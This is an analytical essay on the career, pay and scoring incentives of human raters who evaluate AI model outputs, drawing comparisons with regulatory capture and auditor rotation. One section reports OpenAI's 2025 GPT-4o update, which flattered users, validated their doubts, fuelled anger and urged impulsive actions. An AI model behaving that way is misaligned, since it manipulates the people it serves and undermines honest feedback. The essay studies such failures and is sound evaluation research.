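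The study's main weakness is its performance measure, which covers things like completing assigned duties but not whether supervisors were lenient with banks. It was also only weakly correlated (0.17) with the formal yearly evaluations that supervisors reported. A later study by Veltrop and co-authors measured leniency itself, using a survey and an experiment, again at two Dutch supervisory agencies. They conclude that identification with the financial sector leads to lenient supervision. Industry experience made supervisors more lenient indirectly, by increasing this identification, and a strong professional identity again weakened this indirect effect.

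Veltrop and de Haan doubt that waiting periods between jobs or regular staff rotation would help, because they found no sign that supervisors' identification with the industry faded or grew during their time at the agency. They prefer to strengthen professional identity through introductory programmes, follow-up courses and professional associations. In their regression, however, supervisors who had served longer identified slightly more with the industry (coefficient 0.14), so long contact may matter.

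### Do raters identify with the AI industry?

Few raters have the background that made Dutch supervisors identify with finance. They usually come from other professions, which many believe AI has damaged. The 凤凰网 feature is a Chinese version of *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March. In it, Chris, a television writer, describes losing regular work to a company that had begun drafting episodes with ChatGPT, then accepting an offer to write a science fiction script for an AI developer. An Emmy-winning documentary director compares the work to being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. A video editor who rated clips for the vendor Mercor made a milder version of this joke, which Futurism (2026) repeats from the Wall Street Journal.

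A survey suggests that such feelings are common. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Many also worried about AI's effects on society, including disinformation (74%) and surveillance (54%).

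These figures probably overstate hostility among raters. The organisers tested the questions on union members and then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were more likely to hear about the survey and respond. The respondents also included content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI outputs. Still, few of them would probably feel personally insulted by criticism of the AI industry.

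Secrecy about the developer's identity adds to the distance. Raters in the magazine feature who worked out whose model they were training could not even tell their colleagues. Some invented code names for the official code names, so a project called Raven became Poe. But many of the workers in the union survey knew they were working on Google products, and some developers employ raters directly.

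Status influences raters more easily than group identity does. One aspiring screenwriter in the feature uses the title "AI trainer" with other people because it sounds more professional than the tasks, which had included asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans. A contractor on Google projects, who had no paid holidays, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that employers "sell the idea" of being at Google, but the contractor was not impressed. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who support their families with this work but don't advertise it, which suggests that its prestige is limited.

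An AI model's answer can also contain signs of status. The regulators Kwak describes relied on the standing of economists because they could not follow the mathematics. A rater who knows little about tenancy law is in much the same position when an answer cites a statute and uses legal vocabulary. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This makes raters more likely to judge impressive answers they cannot check. It can happen even when the rater doesn't admire the developer or know who it is.

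Social relationships are a weaker route. One American rater in the survey had made friends with co-workers despite never sharing an office with them, and another, whom a vendor had suspended for three months, got back to work because a favourite manager intervened. These ties could well make raters loyal to their team or manager, but they don't connect raters with the engineers whose model they are judging, as school runs and regular meetings connect regulators with bankers. The model itself may be pleasant to talk to, but raters don't have to explain a low score to it afterwards.

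### Growing comfortable with AI

Working with AI might change raters' attitudes even if they start out suspicious. For the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Gretel Kahn interviewed four freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States who had taken AI training work. None rejected AI outright, and they said the experience had made them more comfortable seeing it as an inevitable and lasting tool. Two hoped it would take over routine work, such as sports scores and press releases, and free reporters for more important stories.

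Kwak offers one explanation, citing the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they are already doing. A regulator who thinks that banks harm consumers will find it uncomfortable to keep siding with banks, and can relieve the discomfort by deciding that free markets help consumers after all. Similarly, a journalist who needs the money from rating AI outputs but fears what AI will do to journalism can make the work easier to live with by deciding that AI is inevitable.

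A more ordinary explanation is that they learned something. Darius Osborne, who labelled data for Meta, said the work had shown him how far AI still was from matching human journalism. Bettina Blass, who spent a year and a half teaching an editing tool to write news, stressed its errors and its dependence on people. Bisma Farooq, who went through what she called an existential crisis when she started annotating data, ended up convinced that a machine would never replace a real journalist's feelings. All three had become less afraid partly because they had seen the technology's faults. Four interviews cannot show whether this was learning or rationalisation, and all four people had chosen to take the work.

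A rater can be comfortable with AI and still judge a particular answer severely. Khaleda Khan described her job on the chatbot Grok as "being an editor of a robot". Much of it involved tracing how the model had arrived at its answers and correcting made-up facts. She also wondered whether she was helping to make something that would replace her.

Conversely, someone who resents AI developers can still think too highly of what AI models write. This is a serious problem for the argument that raters' distance from the industry keeps their judgment sound. Someone who believes a model will soon take their job must think it is quite capable. The 36% of workers who expected this may dislike the industry more than Osborne does while having more faith in its products. Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, makes officials trust an industry's claims because they feel close to its people. A rater who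 feels no such closeness may still trust the claim they are rating for other reasons.

Resentment could also make raters too harsh. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join to protect the environment, and which critics sometimes accuse of being captured by environmental groups rather than by industry. Raters who see themselves as defenders of writers or lawyers might mark down a good answer because a machine wrote it. No study here shows them doing so, but being outside an industry does not in itself make people neutral.

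### A profession of their own

Raters also lack the professional identity that protected the Dutch supervisors, though how much this matters depends on what it protected them from. Combining Veltrop and de Haan's coefficients gives a rough prediction of how a supervisor would perform compared with a colleague who was average on both kinds of identity. In the table, "weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above average, and the results are also in standard deviations.

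| Identification with the industry | Weak professional identity | Strong professional identity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Strong | −0.64 | +0.24 |

Supervisors who identify strongly with the industry and weakly with their own profession do worst by far. Those with neither attachment do about as well as the average supervisor. If raters resembled Dutch supervisors, which nobody has tested, most of them would have neither attachment. Lacking a profession would hurt their performance somewhat, but much less than it would hurt a former banker's.

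Some raters are at greater risk of capture. A software engineer who rates code may admire the developer, hope to join the AI industry and regard rating as a temporary job. The usual working arrangements would give that person no competing loyalty. The median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been with their current employer for one year, and more than half had at least one other job. Their job titles ranged from search quality rater to AI trainer and internet safety evaluator, and secrecy agreements made it hard for them to describe their experience to their next employer.

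The measures that Veltrop and de Haan recommend for building a professional identity are also scarce. Only 15% of the surveyed workers thought their training was highly effective, and 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. One contractor lost access to online courses that full-time employees kept. Another had become skilled at judging answers for accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed the work, but her employer switched her without warning to unrelated tasks that changed daily.

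Even so, some of these workers showed the beginnings of a professional ethic. They took pride in improving AI outputs and were frustrated when time limits or unclear rules stopped them doing it properly. A former victims' advocate regularly volunteered for disturbing material because "someone has to train the bot". The union gives some of them a shared organisation, but bargaining over working conditions is different from setting standards for what counts as a good judgment.

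Doctors, lawyers and journalists may bring a suitable identity with them. Khan found she could use much of her training as a reporter, and a lawyer who cares about the reputation of the law has a reason unrelated to pay to reject an invented statute. But the identity that helped in the Netherlands was tied to overseeing, and belonging to the profession whose work an AI model imitates could have a different effect. Osborne felt he wasn't using his journalism skills at all. A biologist with a doctorate, recruited by a vendor for that expertise, ended up doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

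## What raters, and the people above them, stand to gain or lose

Raters who expect no career at the developer still need more rating work. Their pay, their time limits and the scores that decide whether they stay on a project generally favour the verdict that the developer's instructions call for or that other raters are likely to give. Hardly any of these terms reward a rater for judging an AI model leniently. The people who run vendors and write rating instructions do have careers at stake, and often shares as well.

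### Paid hours and unpaid ones

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour among the American data workers they surveyed, for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Google's raters at the vendor GlobalLogic earn somewhat more. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) gives a starting wage of $16 an hour for generalists. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $28 to $32 if GlobalLogic employed them directly and $18 to $22 for the same work if a subcontractor did, according to Wired reporting cited in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025).

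Specialists can earn far more. In November 2026 Malone reported rates of $100 an hour or more for professionals, and a month earlier bianet had put the top rates at $150 or more. A typical expert probably earns much less than these rates suggest. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Someone on $100 an hour would earn that in 80 minutes, so most of these contractors must either work short hours or earn well below the advertised rates.

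A rater paid by the hour earns the same for picking Answer A or Answer B, so the wage alone gives no reason to favour either, just as a flat wage gave the engineer in Tirole's factory no reason to miscount the faulty pieces. But two-thirds of the workers in the survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid for this time. For someone with the median wage and hours, who makes $435 a week, three hours of unpaid waiting would reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that critics accuse the outsourcing companies that run such work of underpayment and wage theft.

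Raters who skip a task may go back to waiting without pay, which gives them a reason to accept tasks they aren't qualified for. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 13% of workers said they never received tasks without adequate training. According to Android Authority, when Google began asking its raters to judge the parts of an answer they understood, it also asked them to note that they lacked the expertise. The prospect of unpaid waiting pushes raters to give a verdict but doesn't favour a lenient one. Still, a rater who can't check an answer has little to judge it by except how it looks.

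### Time allowances

In the survey, 69% of workers had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. A worker at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for five, which would cut a $15 wage to $7.50. At the vendor Outlier, some tasks expired after an hour, and a rater who ran over earned nothing for that hour.

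Some of this pressure comes from competition between vendors. One rater recalled a meeting, held before the company had won the project, at which the person in charge of all rating projects for Google told staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

When a rater compares two answers, hurrying favours whichever is easier to approve quickly. In the deposit example that was Answer B, with its flat statement and citation. Hurrying can't favour AI models as such in these comparisons, because models usually wrote both answers. When a rater checks a single answer, hurrying probably does help the model somewhat, because approving takes a moment while rejecting often means finding the error and explaining it.

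Some tasks reward harshness instead. Outlier gave one worker two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and paid nothing if the attempt failed. A worker paid this way has a reason to count doubtful misbehavior as real. A developer or vendor can therefore bias verdicts toward leniency or harshness by choosing what to pay for, however the rater feels about the model.

### Scores for matching a key or a majority

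Vendors want to know whether raters work carefully, but for most tasks they have no independent record of the right answer. One common check is to mix in test questions whose answers the vendor or developer has already decided. Another is to compare each rater's verdicts with other people's on the same task. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scored raters every week on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses that came up each day.

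For a rater who wants to keep the job, both methods work in the same way:

value of a verdict = V × (chance that the key, or the majority, gives the same verdict)

Here V is the value of a match in continued work. The formula has no term for the truth, which affects the rater's reward only if the key records it or the majority sees it.

Suppose the rater in the deposit example prefers Answer A because she notices that the statute cited in Answer B covers something else. She also expects 70% of other raters to miss this. If matching the majority is worth $2 to her in future work, choosing B has an expected value of $1.40 and choosing A has an expected value of $0.60. Choosing the answer she thinks is better therefore costs her 80 cents, on a five-minute task that pays $1.25 at the median wage. If the vendor instead scored her against a key written by a competent tenancy lawyer, she would gain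 by choosing A. This incentive rewards accurate ratings only to the extent that the key is accurate, and it extends to ordinary questions when raters can't tell them from test questions.

The AI model can indirectly affect what raters earn. If its confident tone misleads most raters, the few who see through it earn less under a rule that rewards agreement. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct answers, so the evaluators could be misled but had no reason to report something they didn't believe. Commercial raters may both be misled and have a reason to report something they don't believe.

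Few raters could do this sum, because most don't know exactly how their employer scores them. They probably have to guess what a typical reviewer wants. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described a non-expert marking down one of their responses. The worker had to appeal, and managers often preferred to advise people in this position to raise their average by completing more tasks. The worker considered the projects subjective, though the company liked to describe them as objective.

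Korn and Welty (2026), who work at Google, point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that people approach problems from different perspectives and often disagree about the result. Agreement is therefore a poorer guide to quality than it would be if disagreement came mostly from carelessness. They add that very little research has studied what happens when developers ignore this disagreement. A scoring rule that penalises minority verdicts goes further than ignoring them, because it gives raters a reason to stop expressing them.

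Raters may eventually stop noticing that the standards they apply are someone else's. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies whose workers labelled images for clients. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped how the workers interpreted the images. The workers mostly took the imposed categories for granted, as a technical matter. The study covered only two companies, and labelling images is different from judging a legal explanation. But it suggests that a rater who starts applying the client's definition of "helpful" to protect a score may come to believe in that definition, and removing the score would then change little.

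This is a fault only where the developer wants independent evidence. It then gets its own view back, and may not realise it.

### Dismissal without notice

In September 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, emailed its data annotation team that it was laying off at least 500 of them. They lost access to company systems the same day, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which relays reporting by Business Insider. The team had 1,500 members before the layoffs, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI was dismissing generalists while planning to increase its team of specialists tenfold.

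GlobalLogic's workforce of Google raters also shrank, from about 1,800 in January 2025 to about 1,400 by late May. Fraizer reports that some learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning. In August, GlobalLogic and other contractors dismissed more than 200 people. Goreja reports that Andrew Lauzon, who was dismissed by email on 15 August, asked why and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Google replied that the contractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. Jobs with better-known vendors in the expert market aren't necessarily more secure. Futurism describes Mercor suddenly dismissing thousands of data labellers, then rehiring them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

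Suspension is more common than mass dismissal. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. Krista Pawloski, who finds tasks through an Amazon platform, said platforms withhold the reasons to keep scammers from learning the rules. The motive is reasonable, but withholding the reasons also keeps honest raters from knowing what they did wrong.

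The threat of dismissal can bias raters' verdicts only if they think those verdicts affect who is dismissed. The experts in De Chiara and Schwarz's model could see what their predecessors had gained by being lenient, but raters who watch colleagues disappear learn little about whether leniency would have helped. Nobody in these accounts lost work for marking a model too harshly, and one worker with a doctorate said employers let people go at random, whether they had done a good or a bad job.

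The clearest pattern at GlobalLogic was of workers losing their jobs after union activity. Ricardo Levario, who had circulated a survey about pay and conditions, lost his job a few hours after the head of human resources answered his whistleblower complaint. Michael Bailey lost his job after sharing a recording of his disciplinary meeting with union members. Both filed complaints with the federal labour board. These cases involve working conditions rather than verdicts on AI outputs, but they could easily make raters cautious about other criticism too.

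An AI fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, and said employers sometimes revised them three or four times in a row. Raters are among the first to notice such faults, but they have little reason to spend unpaid time reporting them. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, even though it expected 97% accuracy.

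### Do contractors become staff?

Some raters hope for a career. Levario left elementary school teaching and joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 super raters, excited about a new career in technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he had become a task lead by February 2025. GlobalLogic gave him a small raise with the promotion, but 70% of other workers it promoted got none. Another rater, Alex, got a full-time position there, but by her account nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project stayed on contract.

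Both of these moves were within a vendor. There is much less evidence of contractors joining a developer's permanent staff. aigigjobs' *The Gig-to-Full-Time Pipeline*, a blog post for people seeking this kind of work, asserts that gig workers go on to full-time jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies, though it calls the path uncommon. A site for job-seekers has an obvious interest in saying so. Such moves may well happen now and then, but there seem to be no published figures on how often.

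Judging by the available numbers, even a full-time job at a vendor is unlikely for most raters. In a report commissioned by Scale AI, Oxford Economics (2025) estimated that data annotation gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a chance to earn money and also supported 9,000 full-time jobs. Even if former contractors had filled all of those jobs, there would be only one for every 22 people doing contract work. The same report found that many annotators saw the role as a "stepping stone to future professional growth", according to The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). That growth might well happen outside the AI industry.

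People can change their behaviour in pursuit of a job even when they are unlikely to get it. But a rater who wanted to impress GlobalLogic would need to work fast and match its scoring key. Rating the AI model leniently would help only if the key was too lenient. The hope of promotion therefore mostly gives raters more reason to follow the developer's instructions. Some workers lose this hope after a while. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that those who had been promised raises were the first to go.

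Working directly for a developer also doesn't guarantee a career there. xAI had its tutors on its own payroll, which made them closer to the company than most raters are, but it could still dismiss a third of them in one evening.

### Vendors and their customers

Vendors' managers have much more to gain from pleasing a developer than raters do. GlobalLogic's raters work under a contract with Google, and Fraizer points out that nothing prevents Google from cancelling it. Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Information reported, based on documents, that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. A vendor with only a handful of such customers could lose much of its revenue by annoying one of them.

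The vendor's dependence on its customer does little harm when the customer wants to know where its model fails. When the customer wants good results to show to other people, the vendor has a reason to supply them, much as credit-rating agencies before 2008 had a reason to give high ratings to securities whose issuers paid them.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company was extending its services from the leading AI developers to businesses that use AI. For these businesses, Mercor tests how well AI agents do their work. Foody writes that it serves both kinds of customer with the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods. A business may therefore buy its tests from a company that also earns money from the developers of the models being tested.

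Foody presents the overlap as an advantage because work for one side improves work for the other, which could be true. A wider range of customers should also make Mercor less dependent on any one developer, and businesses would have little use for tests they didn't trust. Nothing suggests that Mercor has biased an evaluation, but its staff have a direct interest in keeping both sides happy. The funding round Foody was announcing raised $750 million and valued the company at $20 billion, twice the figure Bloomberg Law had given in April. It also let employees sell some of their shares.

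Some vendors have ties to a developer beyond a contract. In mid-2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta's new Superintelligence Labs with a group of senior researchers, according to the job board aitrainer.work. Scale had also been selling data work to Meta's competitors. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship after the deal.

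The revolving door does exist in this industry, but well above the level of the raters. The head of a company that supplied ratings to several rival developers went to work for one of them. In November 2026 the AI researcher Jason Wei moved in the other direction, from Meta to Mercor.

It is much harder to say whether such moves affect any verdict. Wang did not score answers, and Scale's rivals and customers had more obvious worries about the deal, such as whether Meta might learn what they were training their models to do. But a vendor's managers decide who rates, how long a task should take and which test questions count, so they could influence verdicts. Tabakovic and Wollmann's method would be a good way to test this, by comparing how the same raters judged Meta's models and other developers' models before and after the deal. But the method needs records of who decided what, which the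 patent office makes public and vendors do not.

### The people who write the instructions

Developers' own staff define what a good answer is. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the instructions that their contractors followed and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they therefore describe the resulting model as aligned partly to their own preferences as researchers, and through them to OpenAI's.

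Staff at AI developers commonly hold shares or options in their employer, so they gain if its models sell. They also have good job prospects elsewhere. Victor and Holmes report in *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It’s Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley* that when OpenAI had only 375 full-time employees, its former staff already held top positions at other AI firms or had founded their own. A reputation for good judgment should help staff get such jobs, which gives them a reason to be careful. But Tirole's warning that people concentrate on what potential employers notice applies here too. Other companies can see a popular launch but can't easily see that someone prevented a flawed release.

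If the staff, without meaning any harm, tell raters to prefer warm and engaging answers, conscientious raters will reward warmth, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Test questions won't reveal the problem if the same staff wrote the answer key. The raters then pass on a bias they had no motive to create, and rotating or replacing them wouldn't change the instructions.

A developer's interest in its own product can also affect how it treats errors. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects through Accenture, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the client wanted her team to prove which errors came from its AI tool and not from the writers. The team had to comb through each document's history to do this, and also had to correct the tool's mistakes. Kirk is a writer, not a rater, but this arrangement favors the AI because an error counts against the writers unless someone spends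 time showing that the tool made it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A week after the release, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes in unusual detail who had approved of the model and who had not.

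During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

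The model then generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions. Users who tried it in a small A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one, also seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI also spend a lot of time talking to the new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". This time, some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against positive evaluations and user tests, and released the update. It later wrote in its post-mortem that this was "the wrong call".

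The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The users approved of the model, while some of the testers sensed that something was wrong. If career incentives were the main threat to sound judgment, one would expect the users to have been the better judges. They had no jobs at OpenAI to protect, no shares and no payment for a favourable click, whereas the testers were employees who had absorbed the company's standards for how its models should behave. A single episode can't settle much, particularly when the testers' doubts were vague and OpenAI is telling the story afterwards, but this is a clear case of people with nothing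 to gain giving high marks to a model that was flattering them.

It is harder to judge whether a career or commercial incentive influenced the launch decision. OpenAI says it made the mistake by trusting numbers too much, and the quick reversal fits that explanation. But a company also has a commercial reason to be persuaded when users like a new product, and the people who made the decision might not have been able to tell that incentive apart from their trust in the numbers. Kwak faced the same difficulty, finding that bank regulators could usually give a respectable reason for agreeing with banks.

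OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to its hands-on testers. It would therefore rely less on the approval of users, who have no stake in the company, and more on the judgment of testers, who have careers there.

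## What rotating, screening and replacing raters can and cannot fix

A developer that doubts its raters can move them between tasks, test them before and during the work, or replace them. Rotation leaves raters no time to form friendships or come to owe favors. Screening keeps out people who are careless or have strong leanings of their own. Replacement punishes bad work, provided someone can tell that it is bad. None of these measures does much about a mistake that nearly all raters make.

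### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

One can split a rating into four parts:

rating = true quality + shared error + personal bias + noise

Shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, such as trusting an answer because it cites a statute. Personal bias is one rater's leaning, such as a dislike of long answers. Noise is error that changes from task to task, such as a slip or the effect of a mood.

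Suppose that personal bias averages zero across all possible raters, with a standard deviation of 1 on some scale of quality, and that the shared error is 0.5. Averaging over n raters divides the typical personal bias by the square root of n, so with 100 raters it falls to 0.1. The shared error stays at 0.5. (Noise shrinks as personal bias does, so the table leaves it out.)

| Raters | Personal bias left in the average | Shared error | Typical total error |
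|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With more than four raters, the shared error is the larger part of the total error. Going from 100 raters to 10,000 multiplies the wage bill by 100 but cuts the total error by only about 2%.

A shared error affects raters' comparison of two answers only when it favours one of them. In the deposit example, suppose the careful Answer A is really better by 0.3, but raters overrate Answer B by 0.5 because of its confident tone and citation. Raters then lean towards B by 0.2 on average. If their personal leanings between the two answers have a standard deviation of 1, a single rater picks B 58% of the time, while the average of 100 raters favours B 98% of the time, so the extra raters make the wrong result almost certain. Without the shared error, the average of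 the same 100 raters would favour A more than 99% of the time.

### What rotation breaks

The best experiment on overseers' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. The rules already provided for rotation and replacement. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

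Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were misreporting anyway. For one common air pollutant, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Independent engineers measured the same pollutant at these plants and found 59% of readings over the limit. Audits often cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors presumably never took them.

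For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed how a randomly chosen half of 473 plants were audited. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, when the usual price was about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

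Some firms audited plants under the old rules and plants under the new ones at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. Those rules changed whom the auditors depended on and who checked them. The choice of auditors was therefore not Gujarat's main problem, and screening for better ones would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and can't say how much each part contributed, though reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began.

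If the AI model is being inspected, commercial rating already resembles the reformed scheme, because the model neither chooses nor pays its raters and the developer can hide test questions among the tasks. If the developer is being inspected, raters are closer to the old Gujarat auditors, whom the plants hired.

But the auditors could find out the truth with standard equipment, and the engineers who checked them used the same technology and procedures. If that equipment had read too low everywhere, the two sets of readings would have matched and the auditors would have collected their bonuses. The reform gave auditors a reason to measure and to report what they found, but it could not correct an error that auditors and checkers shared.

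American bank supervision shows how ratings can shift when overseers take turns. From the mid-1990s, most state-chartered banks in good condition alternated between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. Both applied the same rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The timetable was fixed in advance, so banks couldn't pick their examiner, which makes the two easy to compare. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared them using ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore got worse in federal turns and partly recovered in state ones.

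Rotation revealed this disagreement but could not show who was right, so Agarwal and colleagues had to look at what happened to the banks. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank whose federal and state ratings were one standard deviation further apart was 40% more likely to suffer severe distress later. These results suggest that the state examiners were too soft, but they do not prove that leniency caused the trouble.

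Alternation also weakened the stricter examiner. Before it began, federal and state agencies had both overseen these banks in every period. After the change, the banks' ratings became more lenient relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Banks also appeared to start adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that the revolving door, the hope of a later job in banking, explains the state examiners' leniency. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were, if anything, tougher. Examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where they had less training and experience. Sending a different examiner from the same state agency would not have changed those conditions.

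Research on company auditors supports the same conclusion. Under a reform adopted in 2014, listed companies, banks and insurers in the European Union must change their audit firm after ten years, with some extensions, and the partner in charge after seven. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) tracks the topics that auditors name as the most significant in each audit, using 6,103 yearly observations of non-financial companies in 29 European countries. These topics changed considerably when a new firm took over, but hardly at all when a new partner took over within the same firm. A likely reason is that a new partner inherits the firm's standard methods and much of the previous partner's team.

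Changing auditors does not necessarily improve audits. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies and found the evidence evenly balanced until 2015 and slightly favourable to rotation since, with results that depend on the country, the method and the question. A new auditor may notice problems that the old one had stopped seeing, and an outgoing auditor may work harder because a successor will soon review the files. But a new auditor doesn't know the company and may miss errors that the old one would have caught. South Korea required companies to change audit firms from 2006 to 2010 and then dropped the rule, while Italy has had one since 1975.

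Moving a rater between projects at one vendor is more like changing the audit partner than changing the audit firm, because the vendor's training and methods stay the same. Changing vendors goes further, but the new vendor usually gets the same instructions from the developer. Rotation is also mostly meant to break up relationships that few raters have, since most never meet the people whose model they judge, and it makes raters less familiar with the task.

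### How developers choose raters

The best-documented rater screening is the one for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers measured how often these choices matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers used their judgment to make the final choice, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement and a score of 6 for the written replies.

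The screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them or using their ratings in training, and this group agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not make the raters visibly more consistent, though its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content.

In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and checked how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose choices were used in training. Guessing would be right half the time, so about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new raters. The models evidently learned mostly what the contractors had in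 common rather than their personal quirks, but this test can't distinguish shared good judgment from shared mistakes.

Hiring more raters does not fix a mistake in their instructions, and InstructGPT's instructions probably contained one. The model sometimes hedged absurdly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because of the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Conscientious raters would have followed that instruction and so trained the reward model to score hedging highly, and hiring 40 more of them would have reinforced the problem.

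Agreement with researchers has remained a common test of raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of training on human feedback, describes two standard criteria, which are raters' agreement with one another and their agreement with experts. Developers use the second to keep only raters who agree closely with the experts. This makes sense when the experts know the answer, but in many comparisons nobody does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this kind of training, reports that the researchers matched their hired raters' choices only 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 46% when judging summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. The paper notes that even raters who understand the task the same way often disagree, particularly when the outputs are similar.

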